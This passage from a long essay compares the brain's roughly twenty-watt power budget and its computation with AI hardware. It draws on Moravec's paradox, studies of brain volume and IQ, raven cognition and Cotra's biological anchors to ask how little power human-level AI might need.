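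Christiano, whom Byrnes quotes in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, thinks very cheap AIs at about the level of crows could do a significant part of people's intellectual work, while another significant part needs much more sophistication. He thinks science clearly makes better use of a human brain than chess does, but he doesn't think anyone knows how much better. He finds it conceivable that a system as smart as a crow, but designed for science and engineering, "would actually outcompete humans pretty badly" in those fields.

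A raven has about two billion neurons. At the human rate of about a quarter of a billionth of a watt per neuron, its brain would run on half a watt, a tenth of what a phone draws. The rate may differ in birds, but half a watt is so low that the difference hardly matters here.

Christiano presents this as a possibility that nobody can rule out. A program can learn chess by playing millions of games against itself, because the board is small, the rules are exact and there is a clear winner. A scientist has to decide which question to ask, and may wait years to find out whether it was a good one. Nobody knows how to design a crow-sized brain that could do that kind of work.

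### How much could a machine leave out?

Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues counted about 69 billion neurons in the human cerebellum, 16 billion in the cerebral cortex and under a billion everywhere else. The cerebellum is best known for coordinating movement, but that doesn't show that its 80 percent of the brain's neurons have nothing to do with reasoning.

But the number of neurons is a poor measure of energy use or computation. A neuron in the cerebellum uses about a seventeenth as much glucose as one in the cortex, so the cerebellum accounts for only about a fifth of the energy the two use together. A tenth may be closer, since the cerebellum makes up only about a tenth of the brain's weight. Most of its neurons are granule cells, which have few inputs. By Dettmers's figures, these cells have 7.5 × 10^11 synapses in total, less than 1 percent of the brain's, and the cerebellum's larger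 cells add a few percent more. Leaving the cerebellum out of a machine would therefore save little arithmetic and two to four watts.

That leaves the cortex. Byrnes puts the visual areas at 18 percent of it, and the areas for hearing, touch and movement take up roughly another fifth. The boundaries are blurry, and some researchers count much more of the cortex as visual. If a machine could do without all of these areas and the cerebellum, it would still need a little over half of the energy the brain uses.

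Byrnes reaches a similar figure without relying on anatomy. He guesses that leaving out smell and other things an AGI wouldn't need saves "a factor of 2 or something, not orders of magnitude". He expects a further saving because brains are poorly adapted to science, but he is not very sympathetic to people who think this will make AI far more efficient than the brain. When he reads their theories of how intelligence could work, he usually thinks the brain already works that way or has a better design.

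The table applies these shares to the brain's twenty watts.

| What the machine reproduces | Power at the brain's own efficiency |
|---|---|
| The whole brain | 20 W |
| Everything except the cerebellum | 16 to 18 W |
| The cortex without its areas for seeing, hearing, touch and movement | about 10 W |
| The tenth of the cortex that Byrnes assigns to language and abstract ideas | about 2 W |
| A brain with as many neurons as a raven's | about 0.5 W |

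Only the last two rows would fit within a phone's five-watt power budget, even if its chip were as efficient as neurons. Both estimates are valid only if reasoning can work when cut off from nearly everything else in the brain.

### Can reasoning work alone?

Moravec called reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought", but he said that it works only because much older and more powerful sensorimotor knowledge supports it. People who use his paradox to argue that reasoning machines could be tiny tend to quote the phrase without mentioning this support.

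Moravec also described the limits of the reasoning programs of his day. A medical program might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle, because it had no model of people, diseases or bicycles. Programmers couldn't just add the missing facts, because each new fact can interact with all the others, and the combinations would have overwhelmed the computers. He planned to build robots that could see, move and simulate their surroundings before adding a reasoning program, which would then have organised knowledge to work on. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, recalls predicting in his 1988 book that ten-thousand-dollar personal computers would reach humanlike performance within forty years, or by about 2028. That forecast covered the full range of human abilities, including perception.

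The essay *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* takes the objection further. Moravec had praised programs like STRIPS, a 1970s system that worked out how to stack blocks. Such programs worked only in narrow domains with fully specified rules and quickly failed in the real world. Reasoning about open-ended questions takes common sense, which according to the paradox is hard for machines. Abstract reasoning may therefore not be a separate skill that a machine can learn without common sense.

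Most brain-scan evidence suggests that reasoning relies on older abilities. In 2016 Marie Amalric and Stanislas Dehaene scanned fifteen professional mathematicians while they judged whether statements in algebra, analysis, topology and geometry were true. The statements activated parts of the frontal, parietal and temporal lobes on both sides of the brain. These areas largely matched those that respond to simple numbers and mostly lay outside the classic language areas. The neuroscientist John Duncan has described a network across the frontal and parietal lobes that becomes more active in almost any difficult task, whether it involves memory, arithmetic or telling similar shapes apart.

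Brain scans show where activity rises, but a region may be essential even if its activity stays at its usual level, and some regions that become more active may not be needed. Scans therefore can't establish the size of the smallest brain that could do mathematics.

Blindness is a more direct test of whether reasoning needs vision. Lev Pontryagin lost his sight at fourteen and became one of the leading topologists of the twentieth century. He could see as a child, but people blind from birth also reason normally. In people born blind, though, the visual cortex takes on other work, including language and arithmetic, so their reasoning doesn't show that the brain could do without it. These cases suggest that reasoning doesn't need eyesight, but it may still need much of the knowledge of space and objects that sighted people get by seeing.

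### People who live without large parts of the brain

In 2014 doctors in China reported on a 24-year-old woman who had come to hospital with dizziness and nausea. Scans showed that she had no cerebellum, and so had only about a fifth of the usual number of neurons. She hadn't walked unaided until she was seven, her speech had been hard to understand until she was about six, and she had never been steady on her feet. But she was married, had a child and understood speech normally, and the doctors judged her mental impairment to be mild.

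Other evidence suggests that the cerebellum does contribute to thought. In 1998 Jeremy Schmahmann and Janet Sherman described patients with damage to the cerebellum from illness or injury. Many had trouble with planning, spatial reasoning and language as well as movement. Unlike an injured adult brain, a brain that grows without a cerebellum has all of childhood to develop other ways of doing the cerebellum's work.

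Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect one half of a child's cortex to stop severe epilepsy. In 1975 Aaron Smith and Oscar Sugar described a patient with above-normal language and intelligence 21 years after losing the left hemisphere, which normally handles most language. In 2019 Dorit Kliemann and colleagues scanned six adults who had this kind of surgery as children. Each patient's remaining hemisphere had the same networks as anyone else's, arranged in much the same way, but with stronger connections between them.

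Some people have general intelligence after surgery that leaves them with half the usual cortex. This supports the low-power argument by showing that general intelligence can run on something like ten watts, though not that it can run on two. Because the surgery takes away half the cortex that serves each function, it reveals spare capacity throughout the cortex but can't show that reasoning depends on only a small part of it.

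The famous cases are also unusual. Margaret Pulsifer and colleagues followed 71 children who had this surgery at Johns Hopkins. Many scored far below average, and their scores mostly changed little after surgery. Disease had often damaged their brains long before the operation, so the low scores don't show what half a healthy cortex could do. Most patients also lose half of their field of vision and much of the use of one hand. An adult who lost everything except the reasoning areas might have nothing to reason about, and there is no known case of one who could still reason.

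### The paradox in current AI

According to *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, nobody has properly tested the paradox. A proper test would sample tasks of every kind and plot each one's difficulty for people against its difficulty for machines. AI researchers ignore tasks that are easy for both, such as judging how bright a picture is, and mostly avoid tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting hit songs. The remaining tasks are easy for one and hard for the other, so human and machine abilities look like opposites.

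This is a good reason not to treat the paradox as a law of nature. It weakens the narrower claim that matters for low-power AI less, because that claim is only about two particular groups of tasks.

In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, written for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, Erdil (2024) tries to make the evolutionary explanation of the paradox more precise. He argues that a skill's age alone can't explain how hard it is to automate, because basic communication is old and computers are far better than people at exchanging data. He thinks a skill is hard to automate when it is old and being better at it has also helped animals to survive and reproduce, as is the case with seeing and moving.

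He also suggests identifying such skills by how little people differ in them. Evolution has pushed everyone close to the same standard, so people differ less in walking than in chess or mathematics, and they mistake this similarity for easiness. A commenter under Erdil's essay objected that walking seems easy only because nobody remembers learning it. That may explain why walking feels easy, but it doesn't explain why people differ so little at it.

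Erdil predicted from this that AI would automate software engineering and the abstract parts of mathematics and science early, and the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons later. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, adds that people lack highly efficient algorithms for scientific reasoning, compared with perception and movement. He takes the brain as an existence proof that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough for any cognitive task people can do. But he expects the first human-level systems to have worse algorithms than the brain and to compensate with more computing power.

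AI has mostly developed in the order he expected, with systems excelling at competition mathematics before they could reliably use ordinary software. In July 2025, experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. OSWorld tests how well models operate a desktop computer, for example by editing a spreadsheet or changing a setting. People complete about 72 percent of its tasks, while the best score Anthropic listed for mid-2025 was 42 percent.

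The gap then closed quickly. Anthropic reported 61 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September, and by early 2026 developers were reporting scores at about the human level. Computer use is a mild case because a screen is much more orderly than a physical setting such as a kitchen.

Robots were further behind. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models for robotic manipulation, such as folding laundry, still struggled to be general and dexterous in the real world. Driving is a partial exception. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* describes self-driving cars as already much safer than human drivers, though reaching that point took more than fifteen years of testing on public roads. Computer vision was a standard example of the paradox until a breakthrough around 2012. The ideas behind it mostly dated from the 1980s but needed GPUs to become practical. This fits Moravec's view that a shortage of computing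 power held perception back.

Today's computing requirements look quite different from what he described. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, a language model released in July 2025, took 5 × 10^26 FLOPs to train. Nvidia's GR00T-N1.5, one of the largest robot models of that summer, took 5.8 × 10^23, and most of that went into the general model that Nvidia started from. The leading robot models used about 1 percent as much training computation as the leading models in other areas.

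The robot models are also small. The newsletter writer ameliakmichael notes that Physical Intelligence's π0 builds on an open model with 3 billion parameters, and Figure's Helix on one with 7 billion. With its parameters stored as 8-bit numbers, either model would fit easily in an RTX 4090's memory.

So the systems that reason well are the enormous ones, the reverse of what Moravec saw. This doesn't prove that reasoning needs more computing than perception, because robots aren't yet as good with their hands as language models are at mathematics. Epoch AI thinks the main shortage in robotics is data, and that more computing might bring faster progress if that shortage eases. A fair comparison would need a robot with human dexterity, and nobody knows yet how much computing one will take.

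Producing reasoning in machines has taken a lot of computation, however. Grok 4's training took about 500 times the 10^24 FLOPs that Erdil estimates for everything a brain does by the age of thirty. The 1970s programs that reasoned with little computation did a much smaller job, using rules and facts that people had already tidied up.

Running a trained model is another matter. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported in May 2025 that its updated R1 model scored 87.5 percent on that year's AIME, an American mathematics exam for strong high-school students. It wrote about 23,000 tokens per question. R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for any one token, which comes to 7.4 × 10^10 operations:

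23,000 tokens × 7.4 × 10^10 operations ≈ 1.7 × 10^15 operations per question

Students get twelve minutes per question. At 10^14 operations a second, a brain does 7 × 10^16 in that time, about forty times as many as R1 uses. At the gaming PC's 6 picojoules per operation, R1's arithmetic would take about 10 kilojoules, while a brain uses about 14 kilojoules in twelve minutes. A gaming PC can therefore already do the arithmetic for hard exam problems, and the RTX 4090 would take about twenty seconds if it never had to wait for data. But R1's parameters fill about 670 gigabytes at 8 bits each, so holding them would take twenty-eight of the cards.

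## What do differences in intelligence at similar brain power show?

A student who answers every question correctly on the AIME, a US mathematics competition, and one who answers none both have brains that use about twenty watts. Some writers on AI take this as a sign that power isn't what limits intelligence. If the stronger student's brain is better organised or better taught, a better program could make a machine more capable without using more electricity.

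The argument holds only if people differ much more in ability than in brain power, and if organisation or teaching is the reason. Brain scans support the first claim fairly well. The second is harder to test, because nobody can tell how well organised a brain is by looking at it.

### Bigger brains help a little

A larger brain generally uses more power, so the first question is whether people with larger brains do better on intelligence tests. Researchers measure brain volume with a scanner and compare it with scores. They report a correlation, a number from −1 to 1 whose square is the share of the variation in scores that goes along with variation in volume. The first such study, in 1991, scanned 40 college students and found a correlation of 0.51, which would account for about a quarter of the variation.

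Larger samples gave weaker correlations between brain volume and IQ. Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022), in *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*, combined 194 samples with more than 26,000 people and found a correlation of about 0.24, which means brain volume accounts for about 6 percent of the variation in IQ. They repeated the analysis in every way they considered reasonable, for example with only healthy people or only the best tests, and got correlations from 0.10 to 0.37. The true figure may be slightly below 0.24, because researchers are more likely to publish strong results than weak ones.

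Two studies of volunteers in UK Biobank, a large British health project, avoid that problem because the researchers registered their plans in advance. Nave, Jung and colleagues (2019), in *Are Bigger Brains Smarter?*, studied 13,608 adults and found a correlation of 0.19 between brain volume and intelligence scores after allowing for height, age, sex and ancestry. An extra 100 cubic centimetres of brain was associated with about two more IQ points. Their main test had only 13 questions and lasted two minutes, and correcting for its unreliability raises the correlation to 0.25. Cox, Ritchie and colleagues (2019), in *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank*, combined four tests and found a correlation of 0.28.

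The average brain in their sample was 1,168 cubic centimetres, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 111. An IQ of 130 is two standard deviations above average. Given the correlation of 0.28 between IQ and brain volume, people who score that high should have brains about 60 cubic centimetres, or 5 percent, larger than average. If power rises in proportion to volume, those brains would use roughly one extra watt.

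Men's brains are larger than women's on average by about 1.4 standard deviations, or more than a tenth of the whole brain, but men and women have nearly the same average intelligence test scores. According to *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*, a review of the field, other features of the brain's structure and connections probably make up for the difference in size. Pietschnig and colleagues similarly doubt that neuron count alone could explain why some people score higher than others.

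None of these studies shows that a larger brain causes higher scores. Nave and colleagues point out that using a brain can change it, so the causation could run the other way. They add that families who can afford good schools might also have healthier children with larger brains.

### Do better scorers use less energy?

In 1988 the psychologist Richard Haier and his colleagues used PET scans to measure how much glucose people's brains used while they solved abstract puzzles. The people who solved the most puzzles used the least glucose. Researchers called this the neural efficiency hypothesis, the idea that a more intelligent brain does the same work with less energy.

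Only eight men did the puzzles, though. The correlations reached about −0.8 in some regions, but with eight people, a result of −0.8 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.2 to −0.96.

In 1992 Haier's group scanned people learning the computer game Tetris. After one or two months of practice, their scores had risen more than sevenfold, and parts of the cortex used less glucose than before. The study shows that practice can greatly improve one skill without more power, but it doesn't show that some brains are more efficient in general.

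Other experiments found the opposite of the 1988 result. In 1995 Gerald Larson, Haier and others adjusted the difficulty of a memory task to each person's ability, so that everyone had to work about equally hard. The higher scorers used more glucose on the harder version. In a 2009 review, Aljoscha Neubauer and Andreas Fink concluded that more intelligent people tend to show less brain activity on easy and moderately difficult tasks, but may show more on very difficult ones. People have less work to do when they find a task easy, and may stop trying when they can't do it.

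Even if the hypothesis is true, a more efficient brain can't save much energy on any one task. Hard thinking raises the brain's power use by only about a watt, so a brain that did the same thinking with half the extra power would save half a watt out of twenty.

### Cells and connections

If neither size nor energy use explains most of the differences in ability, how the brain is built may explain them. In 2018 Erhan Genç and colleagues used scans of 259 people to estimate the density and branching of dendrites in the cortex, then checked the result on about 500 others. People with higher intelligence test scores tended to have sparser dendrites with less branching. One explanation is that a brain with fewer connections sends fewer unnecessary signals.

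The same year, Natalia Goriounova and colleagues examined living cortex that surgeons had removed from a few dozen patients to reach diseased tissue deeper in the brain. Patients who had scored higher on intelligence tests before their operations had neurons with larger and more complex dendrites, and these neurons kept producing fast spikes when they fired repeatedly. Dendrite size accounted for about a quarter of the variation in scores.

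Genç's group linked intelligence to sparser dendrites and Goriounova's linked it to larger ones, but both could be right. Genç's group estimated how much dendrite fills a given volume, while Goriounova's measured single cells, which could be larger but further apart. However, Goriounova's surgical sample was small and everyone in it was ill, so its figure of a quarter may shrink, as the early figures for brain volume did.

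How directly brain regions connect also seems to matter. Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius* describes a 2014 study in which Emiliano Santarnecchi of Harvard Medical School found higher IQs in people whose brain regions communicated through fewer intermediate stops. In 2009 Edward Bullmore, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, and his collaborators found that people with the most direct connections could hold more in their working memory, though they tested only 29 people.

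Better organisation may therefore use some energy itself. Long connections use a lot of energy, but Bullmore concluded that "you can't simply minimize wiring". Faster signals also take more energy, since doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use but raises its speed by only about 40 percent. A larger dendritic tree has more membrane to keep charged. In principle, some brains might do better partly by using their energy differently and partly by using slightly more.

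### From people to programs

Some people who expect AI to become dangerous argue that small changes to a mind's structure, way of learning or curriculum can produce large gains in ability. Their evidence is that people alive today differ greatly in what they can achieve, though they have nearly the same hardware and similar amounts of experience to learn from. If the argument is right, AI developers could make much more capable systems without adding chips.

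Intelligence tests are weak evidence that differences in intelligence between people are large, because scores show only how people rank. Test makers set the average at 100 and the standard deviation at 15, and choose questions that spread people out. An IQ of 150 doesn't mean someone is one and a half times as intelligent as a person with an IQ of 100, and the tests can't show whether the real gap is 5 percent or a factor of fifty.

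In many countries, average IQ scores rose by about three points a decade during the twentieth century. By the standards of 2000, the average person in 1900 would have scored about 70, near the level doctors associate with intellectual disability. Yet the people of 1900 ran farms, railways and governments, so whatever improved over the century can't have been the ability to do everything that intelligence is good for.

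The curriculum part of the claim has better support. In 2018 Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined studies of more than 600,000 people and found that each extra year of schooling raised IQ scores by one to five points, a modest gain. Schooling doesn't make brains use more power, so this is a clear case of teaching the same brain to do more.

### What von Neumann shows

The usual example in these discussions is John von Neumann, who made major contributions to quantum mechanics, game theory and computer design. Byrnes uses him as the standard for human-level AI. In a comment on Cannell's *Brain Efficiency*, one reader argued that von Neumann clearly shows that a human brain can be orders of magnitude more productive without using significantly more energy. The reader added that humans are probably the least intelligent species that could have built a technological civilisation, since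 we built one as soon as we could, and so we reveal little about the limits of biology.

Cannell agreed with the reader that being the first species to build a civilisation reveals little about those limits, but he rejected the use of von Neumann as evidence of a brain orders of magnitude more productive than others. He had mentioned von Neumann only as an example of a "mentat", a word from the novel *Dune* for a person trained to calculate like a computer. Such people show that a brain can learn efficient circuits for arithmetic, a task evolution never prepared it for.

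They were partly talking about different things. Cannell's essay lists software efficiency, meaning how well a brain's learned algorithms suit important tasks, but says it doesn't directly address that topic. Von Neumann's neurons presumably used as much energy per spike as anyone else's, so if he was more efficient, the difference was in his software.

Von Neumann may also have been less superhuman than people think. An essay in the newsletter The Intrinsic Perspective lists popular stories about him that its author considers false, including that he could do eight-digit calculations in his head at six and recite any book he had ever read. The author thinks rare genes aren't needed to explain his abilities, and emphasises the time and place he grew up in. Von Neumann credited his generation's success to "a coincidence of some cultural factors" that made Hungarian Jews feel they had to achieve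 something unusual to survive. The reviewer who quotes this in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of a biography was unconvinced, because Jews in many other countries felt the same insecurity.

Even if the legends were true, achievement would be a poor measure of how much better his brain was, since small advantages can multiply. In 1957 William Shockley, who had shared the Nobel Prize for the transistor, tried to explain why a few scientists publish far more than their colleagues. He suggested that publishing a paper takes about eight abilities, such as choosing a good problem and recognising a worthwhile result, and that a scientist's output depends on their product. Someone 50 percent better at each would publish about 25 times as much:

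1.5^8 ≈ 25.6

Someone 10 percent better at each would publish about twice as much. If scientific work is like this, von Neumann's output could have been many times that of an ordinary mathematician even if his brain was only moderately better at any one thing.

This weakens the claim that brains differ by orders of magnitude in ability, but it doesn't weaken the worry about AI, because the same multiplication would apply to a program. A system slightly better than its predecessor at every step of a research project might finish far more projects on the same hardware. But Shockley's model is only a guess about how abilities combine, and von Neumann also benefited from working on new subjects where important results were still undiscovered. A second von Neumann with the same ideas would have added much less than the first.

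Another commenter under Cannell's essay expected that once somebody builds an AI as capable as a below-average person for $20,000 a year, a few more years of research, or perhaps only months or days, would produce one more capable than a smart person at the same price. Cannell thought that energy efficiency ultimately determines when each level of ability reaches a given price. Human differences support the commenter in that an excellent mind needn't use more power than an ordinary one, but they don't show how long it would take researchers to learn how to build one.

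### Chimpanzees, elephants and ravens

Comparing humans with chimpanzees doesn't separate the effects of design from those of power, though people often cite the comparison to show how much a small change in design can achieve. A chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of ours. According to Scientific American, the great apes have 20 to 40 billion neurons, compared with our 86 billion. At the human rate per neuron, their brains would use 5 to 10 watts. By that estimate, the human brain uses two to four times as much power, and it can do far more, so the comparison is at least partly evidence that extra power helps.

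Much of what people do that chimpanzees can't also comes from culture. People 100,000 years ago had brains about as large as ours but no farms or writing. Their descendants achieved much more on the same twenty watts mainly because each generation could learn what earlier ones had worked out. AI developers who want to copy this need to give their systems good things to learn, and copying the brain's wiring may matter less.

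Other animals show that power alone is not enough for intelligence. A cow's brain is more than a hundred times the size of a mouse's, but cows don't seem to be any more intelligent than mice. Elephants have about three times as many neurons as people, but 97 percent of them are in the cerebellum. Gerhard Roth, a neurobiologist who reviewed the traits that predict intelligence across species, told Scientific American that only the number of neurons in the cortex, combined with how fast they communicate, closely matched intelligence. Elephants do badly by that measure because their cortical neurons are large and far apart.

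Ravens are the best evidence that intelligence depends on how a brain is organised. In 2016 Can Kabadayi and colleagues put food in a transparent tube that was open at both ends. The side of the tube blocked a direct reach, so an animal had to restrain itself and go round to an opening. The ravens did this every time, matching chimpanzees. In 2020 Simone Pika and colleagues gave young ravens a long series of tests of skills such as counting, tracking hidden objects and following another's gaze. The ravens did about as well as adult chimpanzees and orangutans on most of them.

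A raven's brain weighs about 14 grams, less than a twentieth as much as a chimpanzee's. It would use about half a watt at the human rate per neuron, and perhaps a third of that if its neurons use as little energy as a pigeon's. Ravens therefore match apes on these tests with a tenth of the power or less.

However, the tests may be too easy to support that ratio. When two species get nearly every trial of the tube task right, the task can't show which is more capable. The researchers also chose tasks that animals can do without training, which provide little evidence about the long chains of reasoning that people care about in AI. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a given level of ability always requires a fixed number of watts.

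Another of Cannell's readers asked whether his reasoning would also show that animals' brains are close to the physical limits of efficiency. If so, the reader said, efficiency is a distraction and better algorithms matter instead. The question is a good one because a mouse's neurons each use about as much energy as a person's, so a mouse's brain would be about as efficient as von Neumann's when measured in operations per joule.

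### How far could a different design go?

All human brains share one design, so differences among people resemble differences among cars of the same model, where maintenance and the driver's skill affect the lap time. It is reasonable to judge a design by its best performance. Von Neumann's brain shows that twenty watts is enough for intelligence like his, which is a stronger claim than that it is enough for an average person's. But differences among people can't show how intelligent a different design could be, or how little power it could use.

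Evolution hasn't tried many alternative circuit designs. Roth says the brains of honeybees, octopuses, crows and mammals look nothing alike, yet their circuits for vision, smell, navigation and memory have the same basic arrangement. According to Scientific American, such convergence usually suggests that evolution has little room left to improve a design. Neurons also can't get much smaller. Simon Laughlin calculated that axons thinner than about 150 to 200 nanometres are so noisy that a single channel opening by accident can set off a spike. The brain's thinnest axons probably already produce about six accidental spikes a second, and slightly thinner ones would produce more than a hundred.

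These limits on neurons suggest that nature may have come close to the best possible with its materials, which would explain why the most capable people aren't more capable. Chips have different limits, so an engineer working with silicon could do better or worse.

Phones also raise a question that differences among people barely touch. Those differences show that a brain can have more ability for the same power, while a phone needs the same ability for less power. Someone could try to estimate the trade-off from the brain scans. Half of the average brain in the sample that Cox and colleagues studied is 584 cubic centimetres, or 5.3 standard deviations. At a correlation of 0.28, losing that much would lower a person's IQ by about 22 points:

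5.3 × 0.28 × 15 ≈ 22

This figure is unreliable because it extends a trend far beyond the range of people in the data, and Nave and colleagues found that the link between volume and scores seemed to weaken or disappear at the extremes. But a rare genetic condition called primary microcephaly provides real examples of very small brains with a mostly normal layout. Some adults with it have brains that weigh about 430 grams, close to the weight of a chimpanzee's. At the usual power per gram, a brain that size uses about 6 watts.

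Most people with the condition have a mild or moderate intellectual disability, but they usually learn to speak, which no chimpanzee has done. So a brain with a human design can manage language on roughly the power a phone draws. These people's abilities fall well short of a capable person's, but the genes that keep the brain small may also harm it in other ways, so a healthy brain of that size might do better.

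## Do the twenty watts cover learning and evolution?

Twenty watts is the power needed to run a brain, and it leaves out the energy used to produce one that can reason. A newborn's brain draws power too, but a newborn can't hold a conversation, and everyone who takes an intelligence test has already spent years learning. A full estimate of the energy behind general intelligence therefore has to include childhood, and perhaps also the evolution that made childhood learning so productive.

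### The price of a childhood

Twenty years is about 175,000 hours, which gives:

20 watts × 175,000 hours ≈ 3.5 megawatt-hours

A 500-watt gaming PC would use that much in less than ten months, and at ten cents per kilowatt-hour it would cost $350. The computation is much less certain. Twenty years is also about 6.3 × 10^8 seconds, so at 10^15 FLOP/s, Carlsmith's middle estimate for the brain:

6.3 × 10^8 seconds × 10^15 FLOP/s ≈ 6 × 10^23 FLOP

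The ends of Carlsmith's range would make the total a hundred times smaller or larger. An RTX 4090 at its standard speed would take about 240 years to do 6 × 10^23 FLOP. With lower-precision numbers it could at best finish in twenty years, as the child does, but the PC would use 25 times as much energy as the brain.

Language model developers passed this amount years ago. According to Epoch AI, training PaLM, a Google model from 2022, took 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is about four childhoods. Training Grok 4, from 2025, took about 800 childhoods. Yet PaLM could reproduce far more facts than any twenty-year-old and reasoned much worse. Either the brain learns by a better method than these models do, or it starts with something they lack.

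### One lifetime or all of evolution

Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* explains that in 2020 Open Philanthropy, the organisation behind Carlsmith's report, asked senior researcher Ajeya Cotra to report on when human-level AI would arrive. Her target was "transformative" AI, meaning a model whose copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She took the brain as proof that some amount of computation can train a general intelligence, and made several estimates of that amount, which she called anchors.

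The lifetime anchor treats a person's upbringing as the whole training run. Cotra counted 32 years, and according to Epoch AI, she estimated the brain's computation over that time at about 10^27 FLOP, then adjusted it to 10^28. But 32 years at 10^15 FLOP/s is only about 10^24 FLOP, and Epoch AI doesn't explain the difference.

Cotra gave this anchor only 5 percent of the weight in her forecast, partly because human inventions are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. She also reasoned that if a lifetime's computation were enough, projects on the scale of AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing the video game StarCraft, would have had a good chance of producing transformative AI, and none did. The AlphaStar argument is strong against the idea that a lifetime's computation is enough for any reasonable method, but much weaker against Byrnes's view that it is enough for a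 method nobody has found yet.

On the other reading, a baby's brain is the product of an enormous search, and childhood is only the last stage of training. Cotra's evolution anchor is an estimate of the total computation in every nervous system since the first neurons. She assumed that about 10^21 animals were alive at any time, each computing about as much as a nematode, a tiny worm. Her total was about 10^41 FLOP, or roughly 5,000 FLOP/s per animal over 600 million years. She gave this anchor 10 percent of the weight.

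| What the account includes | FLOP | Time on one RTX 4090 |
|---|---|---|
| A childhood at 10^14 FLOP/s, Byrnes's ceiling | 6 × 10^22 | 24 years |
| A childhood at 10^15 FLOP/s | 6 × 10^23 | 240 years |
| PaLM's training | 2.5 × 10^24 | 950 years |
| Grok 4's training | 5 × 10^26 | 190,000 years |
| Cotra's lifetime anchor | 10^28 | 4 million years |
| Cotra's evolution anchor | 10^41 | 4 × 10^19 years |

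Cotra put 65 percent of the weight on three estimates in between, from about 10^32 to 10^37 FLOP. They assume a system that computes at the brain's rate but learns the way present networks do.

The evolution anchor is shaky even as a rough figure. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review of the forecast, gives the anchor as 10^45, but nobody knows how to compare what a worm's nerves do with arithmetic on a chip. The figure is probably far too high as a forecast of what engineers need. Natural selection works on random changes, and most of what it selected for had nothing to do with intelligence, whereas engineers training a neural network calculate how to adjust every parameter at once to reduce the error. But the figure could be too low, since it counts only the animals' brains. Anyone rerunning evolution in a computer would also have to simulate the world the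 animals lived in.

Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected Cotra's whole approach, but in an estimate that *Bio Anchors* quotes from Astral Codex Ten's 2022 post, he put the right figure for training somewhere between evolution and a human childhood. He described evolution as blind chance that eventually finds good things, and a child's brain as already an efficient learner. That range spans about seventeen orders of magnitude, but it seems right that both ends are wrong. The childhood figure leaves out what a child is born with, and engineers don't have to repeat evolution from worms onward.

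### What fits in the genome

Whatever evolution's search cost, parents pass on its results mostly as DNA, and there isn't much of it. The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters. Each is one of four kinds, so it holds two bits:

3.1 × 10^9 letters × 2 bits ≈ 6.2 × 10^9 bits ≈ 0.8 gigabytes

Even if every letter helped to build the brain, the genome would supply only one bit for every 16,000 synapses. It therefore can't list what an adult knows, or even which neurons connect to which. It can only hold rules for growing a brain and for changing it with experience. The head start from evolution may be very valuable, but it has to contain little information.

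Byrnes also thinks that nearly all of the cortex, which consists of about 100 million repeating units with roughly six layers each, runs the same learning algorithm from a random starting point. On this view, evolution discovered one learning method that, applied to different data, lets people learn to see, speak and do algebra. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, he mostly rejects the idea that the brain's design is like the product of training on millions of lifetimes. He expects that some fine-tuning remains in the network's layout and in settings such as how fast it learns, but that a small team could work it out by trial and error.

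The slow development of babies fits this view. The speculative essay *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* points out that some prey animals walk within hours of birth, while a child needs more than 5,000 hours before it can crawl. If evolution had built many skills into people, crawling would likely be one of them. But human babies are born with weak muscles and immature nerves, so their late crawling is only modest evidence about the cortex.

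One reader of Byrnes's 2025 essay suspected that parts of the algorithm aren't in the genes, because other machinery in the cell and the growing body builds them during development. The objection is weaker if it is about information, because a short program can print a billion digits of pi without containing them. But DNA is short partly because a living cell does so much with it. A rule that takes a few letters in DNA, such as "make this protein", might take a long program to imitate on a chip. So the genome's 0.8 gigabytes are a good guide to how much evolution discovered, but not to how long an engineered version will be.

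A short method can also be very hard to find. A program 125 characters long is one of about 10^301 possible strings of a thousand bits, and nobody could try them all. Besides the Riemann Hypothesis, Byrnes gives the example of the theory of cause and effect, which confused researchers for decades before Judea Pearl and others produced a simple framework. One of Byrnes's readers used the same point against him, asking why we should expect to find the cortex's algorithm in the next ten years when neuroscience is an old field and still hasn't found it.

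The reply that would matter most if true is that engineers have already found the main principles. Several quite different designs of language model perform about equally well, which suggests that design matters less than the amount of training. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* notes that researchers have proposed many learning rules that real neurons could follow, but none has beaten backpropagation, the standard way to train artificial networks. Geoffrey Hinton has even suggested that GPT-4 has "actually got a much better learning algorithm than us".

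Byrnes's best answer is that these designs may all perform alike because they share a limitation, such as learning mainly by imitating human text. Children who grow up without a grammatical language invent one, as deaf children did in Nicaragua, and he doubts that a language model could do the same from scratch. The evidence doesn't settle this. Nobody has found a learning rule that beats backpropagation, but the cortex is still unexplained and may use a rule that hasn't been compared because nobody has thought of it.

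### Why people need so little data

Present networks need far more to learn from than people do, which would be odd if they already learned as well as brains. Someone who read or listened at 3.5 words a second for sixteen hours a day would take in about 1.5 billion words in twenty years. Developers train large language models on trillions. Some researchers test how well models learn from little text by training them on about 100 million words, roughly what a child encounters.

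One common explanation is that people also take in an enormous amount of raw data through their senses. But most of it is repetition, since a room looks much the same from one second to the next, and people born blind or deaf often reason normally despite missing much of it. Another explanation is that children choose what to learn by exploring and asking questions. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* objects that children will watch the same video hundreds of times, and that their exploring often looks random. Giving a machine a body hasn't helped much so far either, since training on robot data has not made models better at other tasks.

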